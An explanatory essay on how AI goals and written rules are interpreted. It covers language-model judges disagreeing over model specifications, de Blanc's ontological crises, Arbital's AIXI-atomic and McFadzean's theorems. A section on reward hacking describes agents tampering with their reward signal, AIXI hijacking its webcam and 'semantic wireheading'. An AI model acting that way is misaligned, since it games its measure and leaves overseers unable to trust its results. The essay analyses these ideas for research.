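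If the local version of the claim holds, two networks might both place laboratory diamonds closest to mined ones, moissanite (a clear, hard imitation) a little further away, and glass much further. This similarity counts against a reading such as "diaglass", which groups examined diamonds with unexamined glass even though both networks place diamonds and glass far apart. But the networks could still draw the boundary of "diamond" in different places. If one includes moissanite and the other doesn't, five moissanites will be worth more than two diamonds under one network's reading but not under the other's. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that, without a standard for what fixes a representation's content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for shared content.

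Most of these tests also use networks that classify or describe inputs. Acting on a goal requires a model that predicts what actions will do, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such models as largely unexplored.

### Several judges and one text

Companies now write down how they want their language models to behave, as in OpenAI's model specification and Anthropic's constitution. Developers often use other language models to check whether a response complies with such a document, so researchers can give several models the same document and compare their verdicts.

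*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests. Their developers trained them on different principles, so this doesn't show that the models read one text differently. In a better test of that, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all received the full OpenAI specification and judged whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it.

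Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1 per cent of the responses, o3 with 35.5 per cent and Gemini with 36.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the responses. Claude and o3 agreed least, and they would have agreed about half the time if each had flagged responses at random at its own rate. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for the three judges. The cases were unusually hard, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests.

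Some of the disagreements arose because the judges interpreted a word differently, such as "factual" or "advice". In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied an accurate one. Claude 4 Sonnet ruled that leaving out established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy, while o3 found no falsehood in the response. In another case, the judges disagreed about whether a worked example of how a bank assesses loans was financial advice that needed a disclaimer.

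Other disagreements were about which principle should prevail. A user asked a model to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into modern slang, and the model refused. Gemini defended the refusal with a principle that lets a model push back when a request harms the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet instead relied on an exception that lets users transform material they provide. Two judges could agree on what every word in both passages means and still reach opposite verdicts, because the text doesn't fully specify how to combine the two passages.

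The specification may also contain conflicts. It requires models to assume that users have good intentions but restricts dangerous information, and both rules can be hard to follow when a request might come from a researcher or a criminal. For 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen requests, a majority of the judges found a problem with the responses of all five OpenAI models tested. This rose to 5.1 per cent for requests on which those models disagreed strongly. If very different responses all break the rules, there may be no response that satisfies them.

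### One rule at a time

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged 1,000 real conversations against one rule at a time, which removes conflicts between principles. The 56 rules were adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of them, the models were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 per cent.

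Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departed from a common reading in 13 per cent of cases, the panel would split about half the time. For the panel to split 85 per cent of the time, each judge would have to depart from that reading in about 32 per cent of cases. Some rules are also hard to apply to everyday conversations. A soup recipe expresses no desire about humanity, so a judge has to decide whether this omission breaks the rule.

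A single model's answers can also be inconsistent. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of two responses a written principle favours. When two models both judged the principle relevant, they agreed 73.0 per cent of the time, while agreement within a model was 80.5 per cent. Differences between models therefore account for only part of the disagreement.

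In the same experiments, Clifford and colleagues measured how much the chosen response depends on how the principles are combined. They kept the list of principles fixed and compared a language model that read the whole list with a simple majority vote. The two methods chose the same response 73.4 per cent of the time. The vote gives every relevant principle equal weight, whereas the model can weight some more than others. Rewriting or discarding weak principles raised the agreement to 78.4 per cent.

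*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested more recent models with more concrete rules. Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged conversations between a person seeking support and a helper. Each of the 12 rules described something specific, such as asking about the person's situation before giving advice. Measured by Cohen's kappa, the two-judge counterpart of Fleiss' kappa, agreement between models from different companies was 0.745 for rules in English and 0.687 for rules in Korean. Models from the same company agreed with each other about as much.

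The models gave different verdicts on two equivalent wordings of a rule in 11 to 15 per cent of cases. For example, a rule in Korean required the helper not to finish the final turn without summarising the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the helper's summary but still judged that the helper had broken the rule. It had mishandled the double negative, so the mistake was in the rules of combination and not in the binding.

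Another set of cases tested what counts as asking for something. Some rules had an exception, such as when the person has asked for advice, but the person in the conversation only hinted at such a request. Across the six models, between 43 and 92 per cent of verdicts took the rule literally and so ignored the hint. Han and Kim had a preferred reading of these cases but no human verdicts to compare with the models', and a language model wrote both the rules and the cases.

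People also disagree about what sentences mean. In a 2019 study, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people whether one sentence follows from another. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) notes that people still disagreed on many examples when the researchers collected more judgments or supplied more context. So if two models read a text differently, that doesn't prove that either has misunderstood it, because the text may allow both readings.

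These results are a problem for both views in their simplest forms. The judges agree much more often than chance, which they would not do if every logically possible scheme were equally likely. But they also split over a single rule too often for the world's structure to be fixing every reading. Natural latents might not explain the agreement, because language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing and could all have picked up the same habits of usage. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need systems that learned about the same world without learning from the same writing.

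### Ways to make the judges agree

Telling judges how to interpret a rule can reduce disagreement. He and colleagues took the five rules on which their panel disagreed most and tried twelve instructions based on principles courts use, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its broad purpose. The judges disagreed most, or nearly so, when given no instruction. Nearly all the instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

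In the experiments on support conversations, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.71 to 0.78 for English rules and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Korean ones when models explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. Stating a requirement positively also helped, since the odds of disagreement were 5.6 times higher for rules with negations, conditions or exceptions. A more capable model may need less help of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran for comparison, never changed its verdict between the positive and negative versions of an English rule in the constructed cases. But it was the only model that reasoned at length before answering, and many of its responses were cut off, so it is unclear why it was consistent.

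Models can agree more without having found the right reading. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four language models sort 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal by theme. The models differed more from one another than a single model did when the researchers varied its instructions. Giving them an expert's list of criteria hid the deeper disagreements without resolving them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns of a similar loss when a judge asks a language model for the ordinary meaning of a disputed legal term and gets one answer, with no sign of the competing readings. Models can also agree because they ignore the question. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that some gave the same verdict on legal meaning in almost every scenario. Two such models would almost always agree if they favoured the same verdict.

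Rewriting a rule reduced disagreement the most, but it can change the goal. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised five rules to make verdicts more consistent. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 for one rule and from 0.413 to 0.033 for another. All the verdicts came from a single model following twelve different instructions, so the result doesn't show that separately trained models would agree about the new rules.

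The first of those rules originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The revised version requires it not to "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that gives a soup recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule, while it satisfies the original only if a response can oppose torture without mentioning it.

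## Carrying a goal across a change of model

An agent can come to disagree with its earlier self about what its goal means, much as two judges can disagree over a rule. Suppose a robot has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, where its builders defined temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may contain no variable for atoms. De Blanc, who gives this example, calls this an ontological crisis, because the robot's utility function assigns numbers to the states of a model it no longer uses. The robot has to bind its goal to the new model before it can plan, and it may then assign different values to histories.

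Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, compares an agent whose model of the world changes to a devout Christian who loses her faith but still wants to help the poor, and so has to ground that goal in her new view of the world. Pärnpuu also argues that carrying a goal across such a change involves several problems of different difficulty. The new model may describe the same things in more detail, the context of the goal may change, or the object of the goal may turn out not to exist, as when someone asks an agent to find a sister he doesn't have.

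### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc's agent models its surroundings with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the surroundings move to another state, and the sensors give a reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix A lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

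The utility function U gives numbers to the states of the old model, O₀, but the agent now trusts a new model, O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ : O₁ → O₀ and gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". The map runs from new to old because U accepts only old states. It can also divide a new state y among several old states x, and y then gets the weighted average of their utilities:

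(U∘φ)(y) = Σ φ(x | y)·U(x), summed over every old state x

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. φ should match each state with its counterpart when the models have the same structure, and come close to doing so when their structures are nearly the same.

To measure this, he adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, though it needn't be a true inverse.) The agent can then predict the result of an action in the new model by a detour. It translates its current state into the old model with φ, works out the result of the action there, and translates that result back with ψ. Good maps make the detour agree with the new model's own prediction. They also make the opposite detour work, and they preserve the sensor readings. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimise a sum of divergences:

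Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The sums run over the actions, and D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two matrices. The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's explanation in words rather than his displayed formula, which has an extra map in each term that gives matrices whose sizes don't match.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four cells, from left to right, have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

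A simple search program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and the best result after ten runs was this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

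Only old cell 4 had any utility, so the new utilities are the bottom row: 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should still stand at the right end.

This result arises because the sensors always report the right end in new cell 5, and among the old cells only cell 4 gives that reading. If φ sent new cell 5 to old cell 4 with a probability of 0.9, the detour would predict the right reading only 90 per cent of the time, which would add about 0.15 bits to the divergence. If φ gave any other new cell some probability of going to old cell 4, the divergence would also increase, because the detour would sometimes predict a right-end reading where there is none.

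The sensors can't distinguish the middle cells, so those cells have to be matched by their transitions. This match is less exact, because no four-cell corridor can behave exactly like a five-cell one. One step to the right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3, but the detour gives new cell 3 a probability of only 28 per cent and new cell 4 a probability of 72 per cent.

This matters for other goals. Suppose the agent prefers to be further right and values the old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The same φ gives the new cells values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The order is as expected, but each of the two middle steps is now worth about half as much as a step at either end. The agent would rather toss a coin between new cells 3 and 5, worth about 2.25 on average, than have cell 4, worth about 2, for certain. An agent that valued every step equally would be indifferent.

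De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hopes others will improve on it. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or models that divide time into different steps. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter calls the search for specific algorithms premature because choosing an ontology raises many hard philosophical questions. Another asks why de Blanc uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. His formula translates in both directions, which partly answers the question, but he doesn't argue that a different measure would pick the same φ.

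### Two states that nothing tells apart

The corridor is a favourable case because its sensors and actions distinguish every old cell. The method can fail when they don't. De Blanc doesn't discuss this, but it follows from his formula.

Suppose a sealed dispenser contains a diamond and a glass bead, one of which is in the delivery slot. A robot can wait or press a button that swaps them, and its camera sees only the closed case. Its old model has two states, "diamond in the slot" with utility 1 and "bead in the slot" with utility 0. Its new model comes from chemistry and also has two states, "carbon in the slot" and "silica in the slot". Here are two candidates for φ:

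| New state | Old state under the first map | Utility | Old state under the second map | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon in the slot | diamond in the slot | 1 | bead in the slot | 0 |
| silica in the slot | bead in the slot | 0 | diamond in the slot | 1 |

Both maps have a divergence of zero because, in either model, waiting changes nothing, pressing the button swaps the two states, and the camera always shows the same picture. The names would help a human reader, but de Blanc requires φ to ignore them. If the robot is 80 per cent sure that carbon is in the slot, it waits under the first map and presses the button under the second.

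The general argument uses a permutation matrix S that swaps old states without changing the old model's structure, so that S⁻¹T₀ˣS = T₀ˣ for every action and A₀S = A₀. Replace φ with Sφ and ψ with ψS⁻¹. The detour through the old model becomes

ψS⁻¹T₀ˣSφ = ψT₀ˣφ

and the sensor prediction becomes A₀Sφ = A₀φ, so neither has changed. In the other two terms, S only reorders the rows and columns of the matrices, which leaves their divergences the same. The new pair of maps therefore scores exactly as well as the old one. But if U gives different values to the states that S swaps, U∘Sφ can differ from U∘φ. This is Newman's problem on a small scale.

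The robot's beliefs could decide between the two maps. If the old model gave an 80 per cent probability that the diamond was in the slot, the first map matches that belief with the belief about carbon, and the second doesn't. De Blanc's formula compares only transitions and sensor readings, so it would need another term to use the beliefs.

The method has a related difficulty with things the old model left out. An old model might have two states, a diamond on the tray and an empty tray, and a new model might add a third, a photograph of a diamond on the tray. The photograph produces the same camera image as the diamond. To predict that image, φ has to send the photograph to "a diamond on the tray", so the photograph gets the diamond's utility. If the robot's builders never thought of photographs, the translation can't show that they would have considered a photograph worthless.

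### A diamond counter built on atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes what happens when nobody translates the goal. In its example, the builders know about atoms but not about nuclei. They design AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulated atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type 6 atoms that bond to exactly four other type 6 atoms, and it can run directly on any universe the agent considers.

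Arbital removes several other obstacles to isolate the problem. The simulated physics reproduces everything the builders have observed, even if this takes some odd rules. Each simulated universe contains one computer of unlimited power, which runs the agent. The agent knows how to calculate its camera's readings from the simulated atoms. It updates its probabilities on what it sees and picks the action with the highest expected number of atoms bound in diamond.

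The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. No hypothesis it considers describes nuclei or quantum fields directly, but a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates them. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results is therefore a classical universe in which an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's camera. AIXI-atomic would try to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside that computer. The Arbital article leaves open what the agent would do as a result, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our world.

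According to Arbital, such an agent in effect cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms with no smaller parts. Giving quantum universes a probability of zero leads to the same choices as giving them all the same utility. For example, suppose action a would produce 200 more diamonds than action b in universes of classical atoms. For an agent certain that it lives in such a universe, the expected utility of a is 200 higher than that of b. For an agent that gives those universes a probability of 1 per cent, and values all other universes equally, it is 2 higher. The difference shrinks by the same factor for every pair of actions, so the two agents always make the same choices.

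A sensible diamond maximiser would conclude that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus with its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a formula for it. De Blanc's φ is arguably a candidate, but only for small models with finitely many states.

Rebinding can also raise questions of value that the old goal left open. The old model had a single type for carbon-12 and carbon-14, whose nuclei both have six protons but have six and eight neutrons respectively. Suppose one history contains a carbon-12 diamond of 100 atoms, and another contains a carbon-12 diamond and a carbon-14 diamond of 60 atoms each. The second history is better by 120 to 100 if D covers every nucleus with six protons, and the first is better by 100 to 60 if D covers only carbon-12. Arbital compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees, once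 we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees share some of ours.

An agent may face such questions long before it discovers any new physics. A realistic agent would represent an aeroplane by its wings and engines when it thinks about flight, and by atoms only when it thinks about chemistry. It might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds in memory, and the goal would then need a new binding even though the agent's theory of matter hadn't changed.

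One of Arbital's proposals is to restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language that its builders can search. A program could then search each new model for things that bond to four similar things. The agent could also ask its programmers about doubtful cases. But the goal would then have to refer to the programmers, and an agent that defined them by their carbon atoms might be unable to find them after its model changed.

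A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the diamond example makes the problem look stranger than it is, because it makes it natural to write the goal directly into a model. The commenter argues that an agent that has learned what "programmer" refers to can use the same method to work out what the word refers to under a new theory of physics. This is plausible when the learning depends on evidence the agent can still use after the change, such as the camera's record of what people called a diamond. But the agent still faces the familiar difficulty that "diaglass" fits such a record too.

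### An agent that never changes its ontology

AIXI-atomic fails to track the diamonds in our world, but its goal doesn't change. An agent that assigns probabilities and utilities to the same fixed set of possible universes never needs to translate its goal. When observations surprise it, it either predicts worse and worse or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, models the new phenomena as combinations of the old parts. In both cases, its utility function still applies unchanged.

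An agent can learn without having to reinterpret its goal. AIXI-atomic can learn to predict every experiment in quantum physics while still counting exactly what it counted at the start. De Blanc's agent faces a crisis only because it moves from one set of states to another.

McFadzean can accept the example, since his theorem makes an exception for agents with a "privileged ontology", and a fixed set of atomic universes is one. He can also point out that although the internal valuation û stays the same, the diamonds it counts are no longer the ones in our world, so correspondence has failed. To keep the content of the goal fixed, as they wanted, the builders would have had to change the binding from atoms of type 6 to nuclei with six protons.

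McFadzean often treats these two kinds of change as one. *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* describes goal drift as the way an agent stays coherent and calls a goal that doesn't drift brittle. AIXI-atomic supports this claim if "drift" means a new binding, because keeping the old binding ruined its goal, but not if "drift" means a new ranking of histories. When the robot's model switched from separate counts of diamonds and photographs (n and p) to their sum and difference (s and d), the robot had to rebind D from n to (s + d)/2, but every history kept its value.

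### "Not guaranteed" and "cannot be"

McFadzean states Proposition 2′ to show that better predictions won't settle what a goal means. The proposition is that even if the predictions of an agent's successive models become as accurate as possible, the interpretation of the goal in those models need not approach a limit.

For example, a robot might alternate forever between the two models of the room to save memory, predicting equally well with each. If its binding always ties D to the first variable in the list, D means n, then s, then n again. The value of the history with five photographs then alternates between 0 and 5 and has no limit. Proposition 2′ is therefore true, but the example depends on a careless binding. If the robot translates D each time it switches, the photographs are worth 0 throughout. Because the proposition is only that the goal "need not" settle down, it would still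 be true if the goal settled down in every agent that anyone actually builds.

The main theorem, which has the same logical strength, states that no combination of intelligence, accurate prediction, reflection and learning is enough to guarantee a fixed terminal goal, meaning an unchanging goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. An agent with a stable goal must also have something else, such as a privileged ontology, an external anchor for its symbols or an assumption that certain things stay invariant. This conclusion is reasonable, since a string has no content without a scheme and accurate prediction alone doesn't pick one.

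In the notes, the last line of the proof makes a stronger claim, that fixed terminal goals "are not stable under reflection". That doesn't follow from the earlier steps, since a goal can stay fixed without a guarantee that it will. In the popular post *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), McFadzean asks what can be stable and answers, "Goals cannot be." This also overstates the theorem, but a few paragraphs later McFadzean correctly summarises the formal result as showing that fixed goals "are not guaranteed".

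The post's main example, "cure cancer", doesn't support the stronger version either. Dividing cancer into many diseases left a gap in the old ranking without reversing it, and a method like de Blanc's can offer a way to fill the gap. Suppose the old model has two states, one in which cancer is curable and every patient recovers, and one in which it isn't and none does. The new model has a state in which only leukaemia is curable, and 5 per cent of patients have it. If φ is chosen to predict how many patients recover, it should map this state to "curable" with a weight of 0.05, which makes the partial cure worth 5 per cent of a full one. Matching the transitions might require a different weight, and somebody who cares most about children might want leukaemia to count for more.

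*Failure Theorems* (McFadzean, 2025), dated one day after the theorem, goes further and calls a fixed goal an "ill-posed object", but this result still applies only to agents without privileged anchors. A companion paper of the same date, *Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport* (McFadzean, 2025), sets the rules for which changes of model are admissible and excludes rigid designators, which are words that refer to the same thing in every possible situation. Together, the two papers rule out the devices that would keep a reference fixed and then conclude that nothing keeps it fixed.

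*Failure Theorems* argues against appeals to the "real referents" of words. Either the true meaning lies outside the process by which the agent carries meanings from one model to the next, and acts as an authority over the agent, or it lies inside that process and adds nothing to the rules already there. A causal connection doesn't fit either description well. The wiring that makes a thermostat respond to Celsius is outside any theory the thermostat could hold, yet nobody has to enforce it. Lewis's answer to Putnam applies here too, because a constraint can operate without the agent having a description of it. McFadzean might still call such wiring a privileged anchor, but then many ordinary machines have one, and his theorem has little bearing on them.

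McFadzean also draws a reassuring conclusion from instability, but his later work doesn't support it. *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* claims that a reflective AI system can't stably want something harmful, because harmful objectives dissolve when the system reinterprets them. Proposition 2′ doesn't distinguish harmful goals from kind ones, so if reinterpretation dissolved harmful goals, it could dissolve kind ones too. Four days after that post, the notes on *Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport* state that its rules admit good and bad values equally, and that an agent can remain coherent while causing a catastrophe.

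### Tampering with a reward

Proposition 3 applies the theory to reward hacking, in which an agent obtains a high score without doing what its builders wanted. It states that a capable enough agent that treats its goal as a plain number needing no interpretation can change its representations so that the number rises while the world stays the same. *Key Concepts* calls this "semantic wireheading". McFadzean uses it to explain reward hacking in general, which he attributes to underdetermined meaning and "not merely causal access to a reward signal".

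The usual explanation is causal. An agent that can reach the system supplying its reward can raise the reward. In Arbital's version, AIXI's builders ask it for pictures of diamonds, and it builds a machine that seizes its webcam and shows pictures to it. This changes the equipment in front of the lens, but "pictures on the webcam" means the same to the agent before and after.

Whether an agent tampers depends on both its goal and its access, which we can vary separately:

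| The agent's goal | It cannot alter the signal | It can alter the signal |
|---|---|---|
| a high signal | looks for diamonds | tampers with the signal |
| diamonds in the room | looks for diamonds | looks for diamonds |

McFadzean is right that access alone doesn't explain tampering. Hibbard made the same point with a small world containing a delusion box, which the agent used when its goal concerned what it saw and left off when its goal concerned the hidden variable. But the goal in the upper row has a definite meaning. It refers to the signal, while the builders wanted diamonds, so the binding is bad but not unstable. Cutting off access also stops the tampering without changing what the goal means.

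Semantic wireheading also requires an agent that chooses to reinterpret its own goal. Suppose a room contains two diamonds and eight glass beads. A robot can spend an hour finding another diamond, or it can rewrite its binding so that D applies to beads. If it evaluates both plans by its present goal, it searches, because searching leads to three diamonds and rewriting leads to two. It knows that it would report a score of 8 after rewriting the binding, but that report doesn't count under its present goal.

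A robot whose goal was for the reported score itself to be high would rewrite the binding, because the score is a number in its own memory, which it can change. This is the upper right cell of the table again. The causal explanation therefore covers this form of semantic wireheading as a special case, in which the tampering takes place inside the agent.

Proposition 3 is more plausible where the agent doesn't choose the change. If engineers train a world-model and an evaluator together to raise the evaluator's score, training can raise it by making the diamond variable respond to beads, even if no part of the system plans this. Engineers could prevent this by training the world-model only on prediction accuracy, although accurate prediction would still leave several possible bindings.

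### Suspending the goal

McFadzean wants to limit how an agent may reinterpret its goals, rather than keep the goals fixed. The agent's interpretation operator applies these limits. When the agent moves to a new model, the operator searches for an admissible correspondence map φ that carries the old referent of each goal term to a new one.

An admissible map must preserve the goal-relevant structure, which is the smallest set of distinctions needed for the goal to guide action. For the goal of standing at the right end of the corridor, the only such distinction is between the right end and everywhere else. The new model may divide "everywhere else" into more cells, but it may not merge any of them with the right end. The map also must not worsen the agent's predictions, and it must treat all agents alike, so that "the welfare of patients" can't become "my own welfare".

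McFadzean adds that an admissible change preserves how the goal ranks the available actions. This condition would exclude the second map for the dispenser, under which the robot comes to want to press the button. Taken literally, though, it excludes too much. A robot might open the left drawer because the diamonds are there according to its old model, then learn from a better model that they are in the right drawer. Its best action changes even though its goal stays the same. The condition makes sense only if the agent compares the two rankings under the same beliefs, so the agent also needs a way to translate beliefs between models.

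Sometimes more than one map meets the conditions. McFadzean lists the move from classical to relativistic mechanics as a success, but it leaves two readings of the goal of keeping a lamp lit for as many years as possible. Classical physics has a single time, whereas in relativity a lamp whose fuel lasts six years by a clock beside it burns for ten years by clocks on Earth if it travels at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Launching the lamp into space gains nothing if "years" refers to the clock beside it, but the agent should launch it if "years" refers to clocks on Earth. Both readings agree with the classical one for lamps that stay on Earth, and the definition requires only that the agent use "some" admissible map.

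Each new interpretation has to follow from the previous one, a rule McFadzean calls the chain of custody. This prevents sudden jumps in meaning, but small errors can build up, as de Blanc's matrices illustrate. Suppose an agent wants only to stand in old cell 2, so the old cells have utilities 0, 1, 0 and 0. It switches to the five-cell model and back five times, translating its goal from the previous version each time. Its utilities are then about 0, 0.57, 0.40 and 0, so cell 3, which originally had no utility, now has 70 per cent as much as cell 2. If the agent had kept the original goal and translated from that, it would have lost nothing on returning to the old model.

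McFadzean's rules would reject such blurred maps, since they erase a distinction that the goal depends on. If no admissible map exists, every action gets the value ⊥ ("undefined"). The agent can continue to improve its world-model, but it doesn't act on the goal unless it later finds a map, because McFadzean considers freezing safer than guessing. This would have stopped AIXI-atomic from pursuing diamonds in an imaginary outer universe, provided it could recognise its giant computer as a sign that its ontology had failed.

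By his own account, the framework doesn't guarantee that interpretation usually succeeds, that goals in ordinary language mean anything, that an agent remains useful after a radical change of model, or that a computer can carry out the necessary calculations. An agent with strict standards might stop working whenever scientists split one of its categories in two, as they did with carbon.

When only one part of a goal fails, the agent normally continues with the parts it can still interpret. It stops entirely only if the failure threatens the system's basic rules or leaves no goal-relevant structure. This suits the man who values both his family's welfare and the happiness of ghosts, because he can still care for his family after he stops believing in ghosts. Continuing is riskier when the lost part was a restriction. If a robot's goal is diamonds minus damage to the building, and its new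 model has no acceptable referent for "damage", the robot might pursue diamonds alone and drill through the walls.

Even a complete freeze doesn't settle what the robot does, because waiting and switching itself off are also actions. They are undefined too, so the robot's goal gives it no reason to prefer them to anything else. Its builders have to add a default that operates without the goal, such as cutting power to the motors. That works for a robot sorting stones at a bench, but a robot lowering a heavy load when its model changes would drop it.
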